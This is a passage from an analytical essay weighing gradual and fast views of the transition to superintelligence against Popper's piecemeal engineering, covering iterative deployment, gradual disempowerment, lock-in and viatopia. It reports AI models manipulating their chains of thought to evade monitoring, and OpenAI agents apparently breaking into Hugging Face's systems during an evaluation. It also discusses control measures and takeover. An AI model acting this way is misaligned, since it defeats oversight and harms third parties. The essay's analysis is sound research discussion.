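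He accepted that there might be only months between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, but a huge number of AIs could do a lot of work in that time. Much would depend on whether their research mainly increased the number of AIs or made each one more capable. He thought an increase in number would be less dangerous, though still dangerous.

According to Karnofsky, most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close, and a person who sleeps under a bednet full of holes doesn't necessarily get malaria. The bednet comparison works well for careless or accidental failures, but less well for an intelligent opponent looking for the holes.

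One of Karnofsky's reasons for optimism has also weakened. In 2023 the most capable models had received very little reinforcement learning, training that rewards a system for good results. Karnofsky guessed that developers would use more of it and that this would increase the danger. They have since used a great deal more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes one consequence in *An Alien Mind* (2026): a model that usually thinks in aligned ways can learn to bend those thoughts to suit its goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives.

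In Karnofsky's picture, errors are survivable as long as rogue AIs are outnumbered and no cleverer than people. He leaves the other conditions largely to luck, as he more or less admits. But he says any work on alignment, standards or security improves the odds, so people can help even without a complete plan.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, base their case on how people adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI would transform the economy and society over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, points out that most people would have considered that pace fast before ChatGPT appeared.

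In this view, "normal" means that people should treat AI as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the thesis later that year. AI's capabilities affect society through a long series of steps. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to accommodate them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a more capable model does not remove the limits on later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

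They also argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives society many opportunities to intervene. Their preferred policy is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and adapting to harms that nobody can predict in detail. Against phishing, for example, they recommend email filters, browser warnings and security training, which protect people whichever model the fraudster used.

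In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. In Stephen Downes's summary, they object that extraordinary measures respond to anticipated harms, restrict people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and bypass normal government processes. Popper would have agreed with most of this. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that resilience requires many more people to act, through a federal government that is bad at ordinary policymaking.

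The AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, disputes nearly all of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals, and argued that such safety concerns make institutions slow to adopt AI. The group replied that hospitals are among the most cautious adopters, and that the boldest adopters determine the pace. It cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor later pointed to a survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Figures this old are weak evidence of adoption now, and doctors are probably not the adopters who matter most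 for takeoff.

The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model for research as soon as the model works, without persuading a regulator or a customer. If that research produces a better model, which then does better research, most of the takeoff could happen inside a few companies while hospitals are still discussing sepsis tools. The group expects this growth to be continuous but dangerously steep, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

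Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, with AIs building better AIs that build better ones in turn. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near this. A year later Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's internal results made him strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't check those results, and OpenAI has an interest in seeming close to a breakthrough, although Pachocki presented the results as a reason for extreme caution.

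The claim that harm comes with deployment also has at least one clear exception. According to a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026 during an evaluation, when they were not acting on any customer's request.

The two sides also disagree about control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, through measures such as auditing and monitoring, and they don't expect this to be especially hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. But the group thinks such measures would be about as useful against a superintelligence as a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service.

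If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, people will have most of what Popper's method needs. They will be able to compare places that use a system with places that don't, withdraw it while the old way of working still exists, and give institutions time to respond. The argument is weakest on human survival, because the AI its critics fear could be one that hardly anyone has adopted.

### Learning from each release

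OpenAI hopes to make the transition gradual by releasing a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company argued that this gives people and institutions time to adapt, and lets them work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI came all at once, developers could prepare only by treating each weak system as much more dangerous than it seemed. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019. If AGI comes gradually, developers can use what they learn from the current system to make the next one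 safe. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. He argues that OpenAI was already following the iterative approach when it released GPT-2 in stages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, a developer can go step by step without releasing each model quickly or to everyone.

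Iterative deployment is probably the closest thing in AI to Popper's piecemeal engineering. OpenAI says it measures and tests its models before and after release, and moves forward in small steps rather than working backward from an imagined end state. It accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model became too risky for general release, the company might keep it in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself.

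This approach helps people trace effects, and it allows some steps to be reversible. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but no developer can recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. The approach doesn't ensure that people survive each step. A company has to train and test a model before releasing it, so the first critical try could come before anyone has learned anything from deployment. The approach also relies on the company to act on what it learns, even when that is expensive.

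By September 2026 Pachocki was worried about the quality of the feedback. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. To check how well its alignment methods work, the company relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons toward an answer. He reports that this is becoming less dependable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can now do more without writing any of it down.

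OpenAI had already suggested in *AI progress and recommendations* that studying current systems could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as recursive self-improvement gets closer. Pachocki goes further and wants developers to scale up their systems only as fast as confidence in safety allows, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing common standards. He doubts that any developer can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. Under his proposal, developers would still proceed in steps, but they would take each one only after they understood the last. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

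### Coalitions of people and AIs

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann published the most detailed sketch of a gradual path, which also centres on defence. She wrote it with substantial help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, and describes it as an early draft rather than a full plan.

Ammann wants to avoid two failures. In one, a single company, state or AI gets far enough ahead to impose its will on everybody else. In the other, nobody wins, and competition gradually eliminates everything that does not help people compete, including safety, beauty and human control. Gradual disempowerment is an example of the second. Avoiding both is hard, because an authority strong enough to end the competition might also be strong enough to dominate everyone.

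Ammann's solution is for people and AIs to form coalitions that can easily reach agreements which benefit at least one party and harm none. Many such agreements never happen because arranging them costs more than they are worth. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, she divides them into the costs of getting information, working out what one wants, bargaining, and making sure everyone keeps their word.

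Suppose two AI companies would each like to test their models for another six months, provided the other does the same. They have to find out how large the risks are, and each has to decide what a delay is worth to it, which is difficult if its staff and investors disagree. Then they have to negotiate terms, and each needs a way to check that the other isn't secretly breaking them. If any of this is too difficult, both will release their models early even though both would have preferred to wait.

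Ammann expects AI to make all of this much easier. An AI that faithfully represented someone could study that person's interests and negotiate with many other parties at once. People would also need prediction markets and similar tools for pooling information, bargaining procedures that don't reward lying, and secure chips and tamper-evident sensors to show whether others are keeping their promises. Above all, they would need scalable oversight, which means ways to check AIs' work even as AIs do more of it.

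A coalition that could make such agreements could pay for protection that markets undersupply. It could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for new diseases, write provably secure software, and track where information comes from. Better defences would help deter attacks, and greater prosperity would give others more reason to join. Each investment would help pay for the next, so the transition would not depend on any single decisive move.

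The gains might be very unequal. Ammann imagines that Alice starts with two units of resources, Bob starts with one, and both double what they have every year. After ten years Alice has 2,048 and Bob has 1,024. Bob always has half as much as Alice, which is what she had a year earlier, and Ammann thinks this may be acceptable. It is less reassuring for someone who starts with nothing, because they would still have nothing after ten years. People whose only asset is their labour could be in roughly that position if AI does the same work more cheaply. Some things, such as political influence, also don't grow with the economy, and Alice could go on outbidding Bob for them.

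Ammann gives several reasons why AIs more powerful than any person might still join. They would gain from trade, while attacking a well-defended coalition would take a lot of resources and might fail. The universe contains so much matter and energy that fighting over the Earth could be a waste. An AI that wanted to build a smarter successor would have its own alignment problem, so it might prefer cooperation to rapid self-improvement. She does not think these incentives would be enough without alignment, and she expects the plan to fail if any actor gains a decisive advantage over all the others.

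She states two other assumptions. She expects AI to improve gradually for at least a handful of years, with occasional changes of pace, such as the current speedup in research from coding agents. She says her story may not help much if a fast takeoff comes soon. She also expects no single actor to dominate during those years, because at least three companies take turns in the lead and developers who publish their models' weights keep catching up.

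Her third assumption is that the world favours defenders over attackers. She calls this her best guess and adds that if it is wrong, there may not be much anyone can do, so people should act as if defence can succeed. That is a good reason to try, but not evidence that it will work. Her point about the size of the universe also doesn't help much in the early years, when AIs and people will still be competing for the same chips and power stations.

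Ammann also thinks that existing methods can produce powerful AIs that are "essentially aligned". Yudkowsky and Soares reject this outright, and the evidence Pachocki describes makes it less certain than Ammann suggests. If she is wrong, the coalition would be handing its negotiations and defences to AIs that might be working against it.

Her sketch does more than the others to help people trace effects and survive errors, and to give them the means and motive to correct those errors. She says much less about undoing a step. A coalition whose AIs did its research, negotiated its agreements and guarded its networks would find it very hard to manage without those AIs, even if every member had joined freely and gained from each agreement.

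## The view that small steps add up to a change no one can undo

Ammann had already co-written a paper on where this kind of dependence could lead. In that paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the world even in a smooth takeoff, with no sudden jump in ability and no plot by AIs to seize power. This would happen through a long series of decisions to let AI do what people used to do, each of which could look sensible to whoever made it.

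Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting companies. These systems also depend on people for work, taxes and cooperation, so neglecting people too badly would harm the systems themselves. They consider this dependence the more important reason, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

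### How institutions could stop needing people

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of the country's output has gone to pay for labour. Most consumers have money to spend because somebody pays them to work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them few other tasks to move on to. A firm that kept people in charge of its investments would fall behind one that let AI decide faster and more cheaply. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected to lose, which would make replacing them even more attractive.

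Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has given citizens bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar revenue and depend less on their people. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits might also depend less on its people. It might need fewer soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue while AI drafted the laws, advised politicians on which ones to pass, and carried them out.

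Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that badly harms its followers has tended to disappear when their society fails. This limit would no longer hold if AIs wrote, spread and read most of the material that shapes what people believe. Kulveit and colleagues compare a mild version of this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the states where they live.

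In the milder outcomes, people might be richer than they are now but have no say. In the worse ones, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

AI could weaken voters' ability to restrain governments and governments' ability to restrain the economy. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Popper might have approved of this as a limited remedy for an urgent evil. Citizens would regain some economic security, but they would lose political power because they would now depend on the state they used to fund. Meanwhile, companies that had grown rich from AI could spend their money on lobbying and on persuading the public to welcome more of it.

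None of these steps has to kill anyone, so the process can satisfy the survival condition almost to the end. But people lose their means of correcting it, because strikes, tax revolts and refusals to obey only work on institutions that need people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which such a loss is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A society that gives AI a great deal of work but can still change the AI's goals and authority doesn't meet this test. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to show more than heavy reliance on AI. They explain how reliance could weaken the means of recovery, but they mostly reason about incentives rather than use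 measurements.

### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson doubts that all of humanity could lose power this way if developers had solved alignment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that even if nobody earned wages, some people would still receive income from the companies and machines they owned. They would also keep influencing culture through what they paid for. He accepts that most people might lose power, but argues that a small number of owners and officials would then hold it, which is a different problem from all of humanity losing it.

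Davidson also expects those few to be warned, because a president or chief executive with an honest superintelligent assistant could learn from it that the present course leads to disaster. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to change course, and AI could help them negotiate. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Because the process would be slow, he thinks people could understand it better once it had begun and respond to problems as they emerged.

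This is very close to what a piecemeal engineer would say. It assumes that people will want honest advice and be able to act on it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence about what people want. The researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case, in which users might come away with a distorted picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm of this sort got a thumbs-up more often than usual. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering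 one.

The study measured what conversations could do to people, not how many people lost control of anything. The problem was most common in personal matters such as relationships, so the findings may reveal little about how a president would use an adviser. Users who leave ratings may not be typical, and two of the study's four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Still, the results give some reason to think that training an AI on what users like in the moment will make it a less honest adviser.

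Davidson imagined something similar when he tried to argue the other side. In his story, people come to prefer AIs that play down the danger, and companies stop selling the more truthful ones because their warnings make the companies look bad. Governments adopt whatever opinions justify keeping up with their rivals. A minority still listens to honest AIs, but everyone else takes the minority's warnings as insults. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. Companies need AI to be truthful wherever they can check its work, and he thinks this truthfulness might well carry over to work they can't check.

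Kulveit's reply to Davidson focuses on whether the people at the top could act. He thinks a head of state or chief executive often serves an institution more than he directs it. British officials still collect customs in the king's name, as they did in the thirteenth century, but the king no longer has much say in what people pay or how the government spends the money. Shareholders and ministers might likewise become the nominal masters of AIs that serve the company or the state.

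A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power by failing to notice. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly to avoid the same fate. The commenter thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. The example is also a problem for anyone who relies on advisers, since Charles knew that Parliament wanted his power and still lost it.

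Davidson and Kulveit also use "aligned" differently. Kulveit calls AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even with such AI. Davidson replied that if AI were this well aligned, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author conceded that the paper says too little about how the two dangers relate, and suggested that gradual disempowerment may make a takeover more likely.

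A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claims that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction, would solve the problem. It would keep each system open to change, but a firm may still choose not to correct its AI if it expects to lose customers by doing so.

Honest advisers therefore seem more useful when companies don't understand a risk than when competition pushes them to take it. Suppose the advisers tell every shipping company that automating all its management will eventually leave nobody who can run a port. Each company may believe this and still automate, because holding back alone wouldn't prevent that outcome. The advisers could help the companies reach an agreement, as in Ammann's coalitions, but the companies would then need some way to enforce it.

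In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, says he thinks the scenario leaves out how societies behave. He points out that feedback in such accounts only makes things worse, and that the people in them watch their society slip away without organising or fighting over it. He expects real people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps well before it happens, much as depositors who believe a bank is failing rush to withdraw their money. The path could then branch, reverse or change abruptly.

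Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete. But people resist largely through the kinds of pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken, so they would have to resist early. The comparison to a bank run is not encouraging either, because the depositors' reaction can ruin a sound bank.

### Muddling through among copies

Raemon, who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, makes still more generous assumptions in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025). He supposes that:

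- superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice
- experiments on AI of nearly human ability reveal a reasonable amount about AI that is somewhat more capable
- people can control some superhuman AIs and use them to build defences against any AI that tries to improve itself explosively
- the early AI economy leaves the Earth alone as a protected zone and has something like property rights

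He also assumes that governments can't agree on a halt, and that nobody fully solves alignment before groups of partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system. He finds the hopeful assumptions unrealistic, but adopts them to argue with people who expect life to go on roughly as usual, only faster.

Raemon argues that evolution would shape digital minds, because they are easy to copy and modify. At least a few will want to expand as fast as they can, and their copies will mostly want the same. Everyone else can safely ignore them while there is plenty of unused matter and energy. Once that runs out, the AIs that expanded fastest will hold the most resources, and without a dominant authority nobody can restrain them. Selection then favours expansion over kindness or anything else the first AIs cared about. Because these minds would think and reproduce far faster than people, thousands of years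 of change could happen in a few decades. He guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years after such a takeoff, though he considers 80 very unrealistic.

The AIs could see this coming and agree to prevent it, which Raemon would count as a solution. But they would have to agree while the AIs that still care about anything worthwhile are strong enough to enforce it, and even a year's delay might be too long. The safeguard would have to be powerful enough to stop ruthless expansion permanently, and designed wisely enough to permit good changes that nobody has thought of yet. Raemon is also suspicious of all-or-nothing theories, but he has concluded that "the totalizingness really seems like it lives in the territory", meaning that the situation itself seems all-or-nothing, not just his view of it.

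This depends on how strong selection would be. An AI that wants to expand will outgrow one that is content to stay small, but it may not outgrow one that expands equally fast so it can protect something later. A reader also pointed out that if the inhabitants of some region of space could defend it against any attacker, they would lose the rest of the universe but survive, though the reader doubted that such a defence is possible.

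Another commenter defended muddling through by imagining someone in 1712 who sees the first industrial steam engines and wants to make sure they lead to a good future. This person might foresee mills, ships and trains, but not electricity, nuclear weapons or the internet, so any detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed and probably made things worse. The commenter agreed that it's hard to see how an open society survives rapid technological change, but found it just as hard to see how centralised power leads anywhere good. If anyone started centralising power now, the people in charge might be cruel, and nobody could escape them. The commenter would rather work on the problems that are already visible, including that one, but doesn't claim that this is likely to end well.

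Popper would have agreed with nearly all of this, and Raemon accepted a good deal of it. Raemon granted that nobody could have reasoned their way safely through the Industrial Revolution, and that people might muddle through until they find permanent safeguards. He admitted that he has no plan for getting those safeguards without some muddling. But he thinks people can still see enough to rule some plans out. Someone who saw the first steam train without knowing what would come next would still have been badly wrong not to expect everything to change.

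Raemon and the commenter still disagree, mostly about whether people can keep muddling through indefinitely. Raemon thinks people must put a permanent safeguard in place before selection takes over, while the commenter fears that aiming for one now would give a few people power that nobody could take back.

### Why a mistake might last

A permanent safeguard and a permanent tyranny would need much the same technology. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe that technology in *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report that the research organisation Forethought released on its site in 2023. Lock-in usually means that people can no longer change something, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. The report defines it slightly more broadly, counting a feature of the long-term future as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out. This definition covers a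 thoughtful society that could change its mind but almost certainly won't.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of the causes that have ended or changed governments in the past. Some governments fell to foreign armies, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after twelve years, and others fell to coups or revolts. Governments have also changed when leaders died or when new technology favoured people with different values.

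Founders could preserve their aims much more exactly with AI than with a written constitution. Later readers of a constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new questions, but an AI that understood the founders' aims could keep answering them. Keeping copies of that AI in many places would protect it against accidents, and computers could correct small errors by comparing the copies. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting a particular bit wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

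AIs could also replace the officials and soldiers whose loyalty a ruling institution now has to keep. If the AIs' goals began to drift, the institution could start up an unchanged copy of the original AI and ask it to judge. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a serious challenge. Popper thought a utopian planner's successors would abandon the blueprint, but AI successors might keep to it. That would make the plan more feasible and a mistake in it much worse.

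The report is about what is feasible, not what is likely. It assumes that someone can align AI with a chosen goal, and warns that if nobody can, misaligned AI may end up in charge. Its most confident claim is that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, especially if it were willing to give up economic and technological progress. Removing only one cause of change may add little stability. The report mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that dictators would have stayed in power only about four years longer on average if they had not aged.

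Karnofsky had listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument about the importance of this century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap on the engineering side, but it says less about whether people would choose such an institution or how rival states would agree to one.

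Lock-in could also come about in small steps, perhaps without any particular day on which it happened. Rulers might first make their institutions stable enough to last a few decades, then a few centuries, as they got better at doing this and surer of what they wanted.

Raemon expects values to keep changing because no one can stop them, while this report describes how someone could keep them unchanged for millions of years. Each could be right about a different world, since rival AIs may be subject to selection and a dominant coalition may be able to suppress it. In either world, ordinary people would have little chance of correcting a mistake afterwards.

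### Fifty small risks

A series of cautious steps can still be risky. Suppose the transition takes 50 steps, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being irreversible. The chance that all 50 are reversible is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one is irreversible is about 64 per cent. The 2 per cent is made up, so the 64 per cent is not an estimate of the real risk.

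Real steps are not independent. If all 50 relied on the same AI model, and people could undo either all of them or none, the chance of being unable to undo them would be only 2 per cent. Dependence can also hide the danger. Suppose the first 25 steps carry no risk, and each of the last 25 carries a 4 per cent risk because the old ways of working have disappeared by then. The total risk is again about 64 per cent, but the first 25 steps would have reassured people just before the risk began.

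The formula also leaves out the possibility that most worries Kulveit and colleagues. A company might be able to take back any single task from AI as long as it still had people doing related work, yet be unable to take back all the tasks together. Each step would be reversible on its own, so the formula would put the chance that the whole series is irreversible at zero, even though the company could not undo it.

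An irreversible change can be good. Few people would want the abolition of slavery to be easy to undo. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good to make some basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be needed to keep bad values from becoming permanent. They suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. Setting up such an institution might itself be irreversible, but later generations could still use it to correct other mistakes.

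## The view that small steps need an intermediate goal

The philosopher William MacAskill wants people to aim for a society that can still correct its mistakes and reach something much better. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and now does research at Forethought. In *Viatopia* (2026), he observes that some of the world's biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence, yet almost nobody has described a good society that could come after it. Without such a description, he thinks, people will get whatever markets and rivalry between states produce.

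He opposes drawing up a utopia, because people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. He also rejects the view he attributes to Popper and Kelly, that people should solve the most urgent problems one by one without any big picture of where society is going. He compares this to hill climbing, a search method in which a computer keeps taking whichever small step leads upward, without looking for the highest hill.

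MacAskill objects that the transition will bring many huge problems at once, and this method gives people no way to rank them. They could speed AI up to cure diseases and make everyone rich sooner, or slow it down to become wiser, safer and better at cooperating. Either choice would address an urgent problem. MacAskill fears that people who look only at urgent problems will take the quick gains and lose far more later.

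### A place on the way

MacAskill uses the term "viatopia", meaning "by way of this place", for an intermediate state in which society is already "on track for a near-best future". Society can reach this state before anyone knows what that future will look like, just as a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

MacAskill also published the essay as *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, with a footnote that defines viatopia more exactly. He takes the best feasible outcome to be one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge it today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by probability, is at least half the value of getting that best outcome for certain.

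Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching 95 and a 40 per cent chance of extinction has an expected value of 57, so it qualifies as a viatopia, while a society certain to reach 40 does not. MacAskill wouldn't recommend the gamble, since he wants a viatopia to have very little catastrophic risk, but the threshold alone doesn't rule it out. He offers another definition for people who doubt that value can be measured on such a scale. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one, so it would exclude the gamble.

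MacAskill describes what such a society would have by adapting a term from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things a society could use whatever future its members prefer. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition. To steer well, he says, people should also keep many futures possible, think about their values, and argue in ways that let better ideas gain acceptance over time. The arrangements that make this possible should be hard to overturn.

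MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity would be safe from calamity and could debate what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one possible viatopia. It might not need to be long, because superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. Another candidate is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on the others.

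### A century of change in ten years

The claim that many huge problems will arrive together comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the amount of research AI could do grows about 25-fold. The AI estimate combines two trends: running an AI of a given ability becomes about ten times more efficient each year, and the computing power available for running AI grows about two and a half times. They conclude that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

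This assumes that the trends last until AI research matches human research. Producing technology also takes more than thinking, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments take time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people take decades to adopt new inventions. But even a much weaker speedup would be a problem for institutions that learn slowly.

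To illustrate rapid change, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The acceleration would be uneven, because people would not think any faster and many institutions would keep their old schedules. They compare this to living through the century at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

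Popper's engineer needs time between steps to find out what the last one did. If a school reform takes ten years to show its effects, and a century's worth of new technology arrives in those ten years, people will learn little from the results about whether to continue the reform. This is a serious problem for piecemeal reform, but also for MacAskill, because people with no time for trial and error won't have time for long debates about their values either. He and Moorhouse therefore want some of the work done in advance. Agreements to share power, for example, may be possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power.

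One could also conclude that people should slow the transition down. Tristan Katz, commenting on the viatopia essay, argued that delay should come first and that anyone who describes a good future with superintelligence should say so. MacAskill has some sympathy with this view, and the proposals he lists in *Better Futures* include slowing the intelligence explosion.

### Reforms that work only together

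A second argument against tackling one problem at a time, which doesn't depend on speed, is that some problems are so closely linked that solving one makes others better or worse. Alexander thinks a reformer should address such problems as a set, changing several policies together while leaving the rest of society alone. He calls this multifaceted social engineering, and thinks Popper offered a false choice between tackling individual problems and reconstructing society completely. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Both leaders had a vision of the society they wanted without planning every detail.

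Alexander explains the difficulty with an idea from the biologist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured the possible combinations of an organism's genes as points on a landscape, with the height of each point representing that combination's fitness. For a society, the points are combinations of policies, and the height is how well the society does. A reformer who only steps upward will end up on top of a nearby hill, called a local optimum. There may be a much higher hill across a valley, but she can't reach it without going down first.

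This can happen with only two policies. Suppose a city is considering two reforms, closing its centre to cars and building a bus network, and its residents' quality of life currently scores 10. If it only closes the centre, people can't get to work, and the score falls to 6. If it only builds the network, it spends heavily on buses that sit in traffic, and the score falls to 7. If it does both, the score rises to 15. A council that considers one reform at a time and accepts only improvements will reject each one and stay at 10.

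Alexander also considers a more generous reading of Popper, on which the reformer may adjust several policies slightly at once. This may not help. Let *x* be the share of the centre that the city has closed and *y* the share of the bus network it has built, and suppose the score is 10 − 4*x* − 3*y* + 12*xy*, which gives the same four results as before when each reform is either absent or complete. If the city advances both reforms together, the score drops to just under 9 when each is about 30 per cent complete, returns to 10 at about 58 per cent, and rises to 15 when both are complete. The valley is shallower than before, but a council that insists on improvement at every step still won't begin the reforms.

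However, Popper did not insist on that as long as reformers checked their results and undid what failed. A council could predict a bad first year, try both reforms in one district and abandon them if the recovery never came. With four similar districts, it could try a different combination in each and learn all four scores. Someone defending Popper could say that cars and buses are one problem, so solving them together is still piecemeal. Alexander replies that anyone who has to stretch the word "problem" that far has accepted his point.

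The better reply to Alexander is that packages of reforms quickly become hard to learn from as they grow. Ten linked reforms have 1,024 possible combinations, and no government has that many similar districts to test them in. A government that introduces all ten and sees things get worse can't tell which one to withdraw, which is the problem Popper described. Some steps towards superintelligence would also affect everyone at once, so there would be no unaffected district for comparison.

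Alexander warns against taking the landscape too seriously, since the height of a point depends on its surroundings. The dodo did very well on Mauritius until Dutch sailors arrived in 1598, and it was extinct little more than sixty years later. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's accelerated decade, the landscape could change while people were still climbing. This would be at least as much of a problem for the designer of a package as for the council that takes one step at a time, because the package relies for longer on outdated knowledge of the landscape.

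### The theory of the second best

Economists have known a general version of this problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published "The General Theory of Second Best". An economy has to meet several conditions to produce the best possible result. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if it can't meet one of them, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

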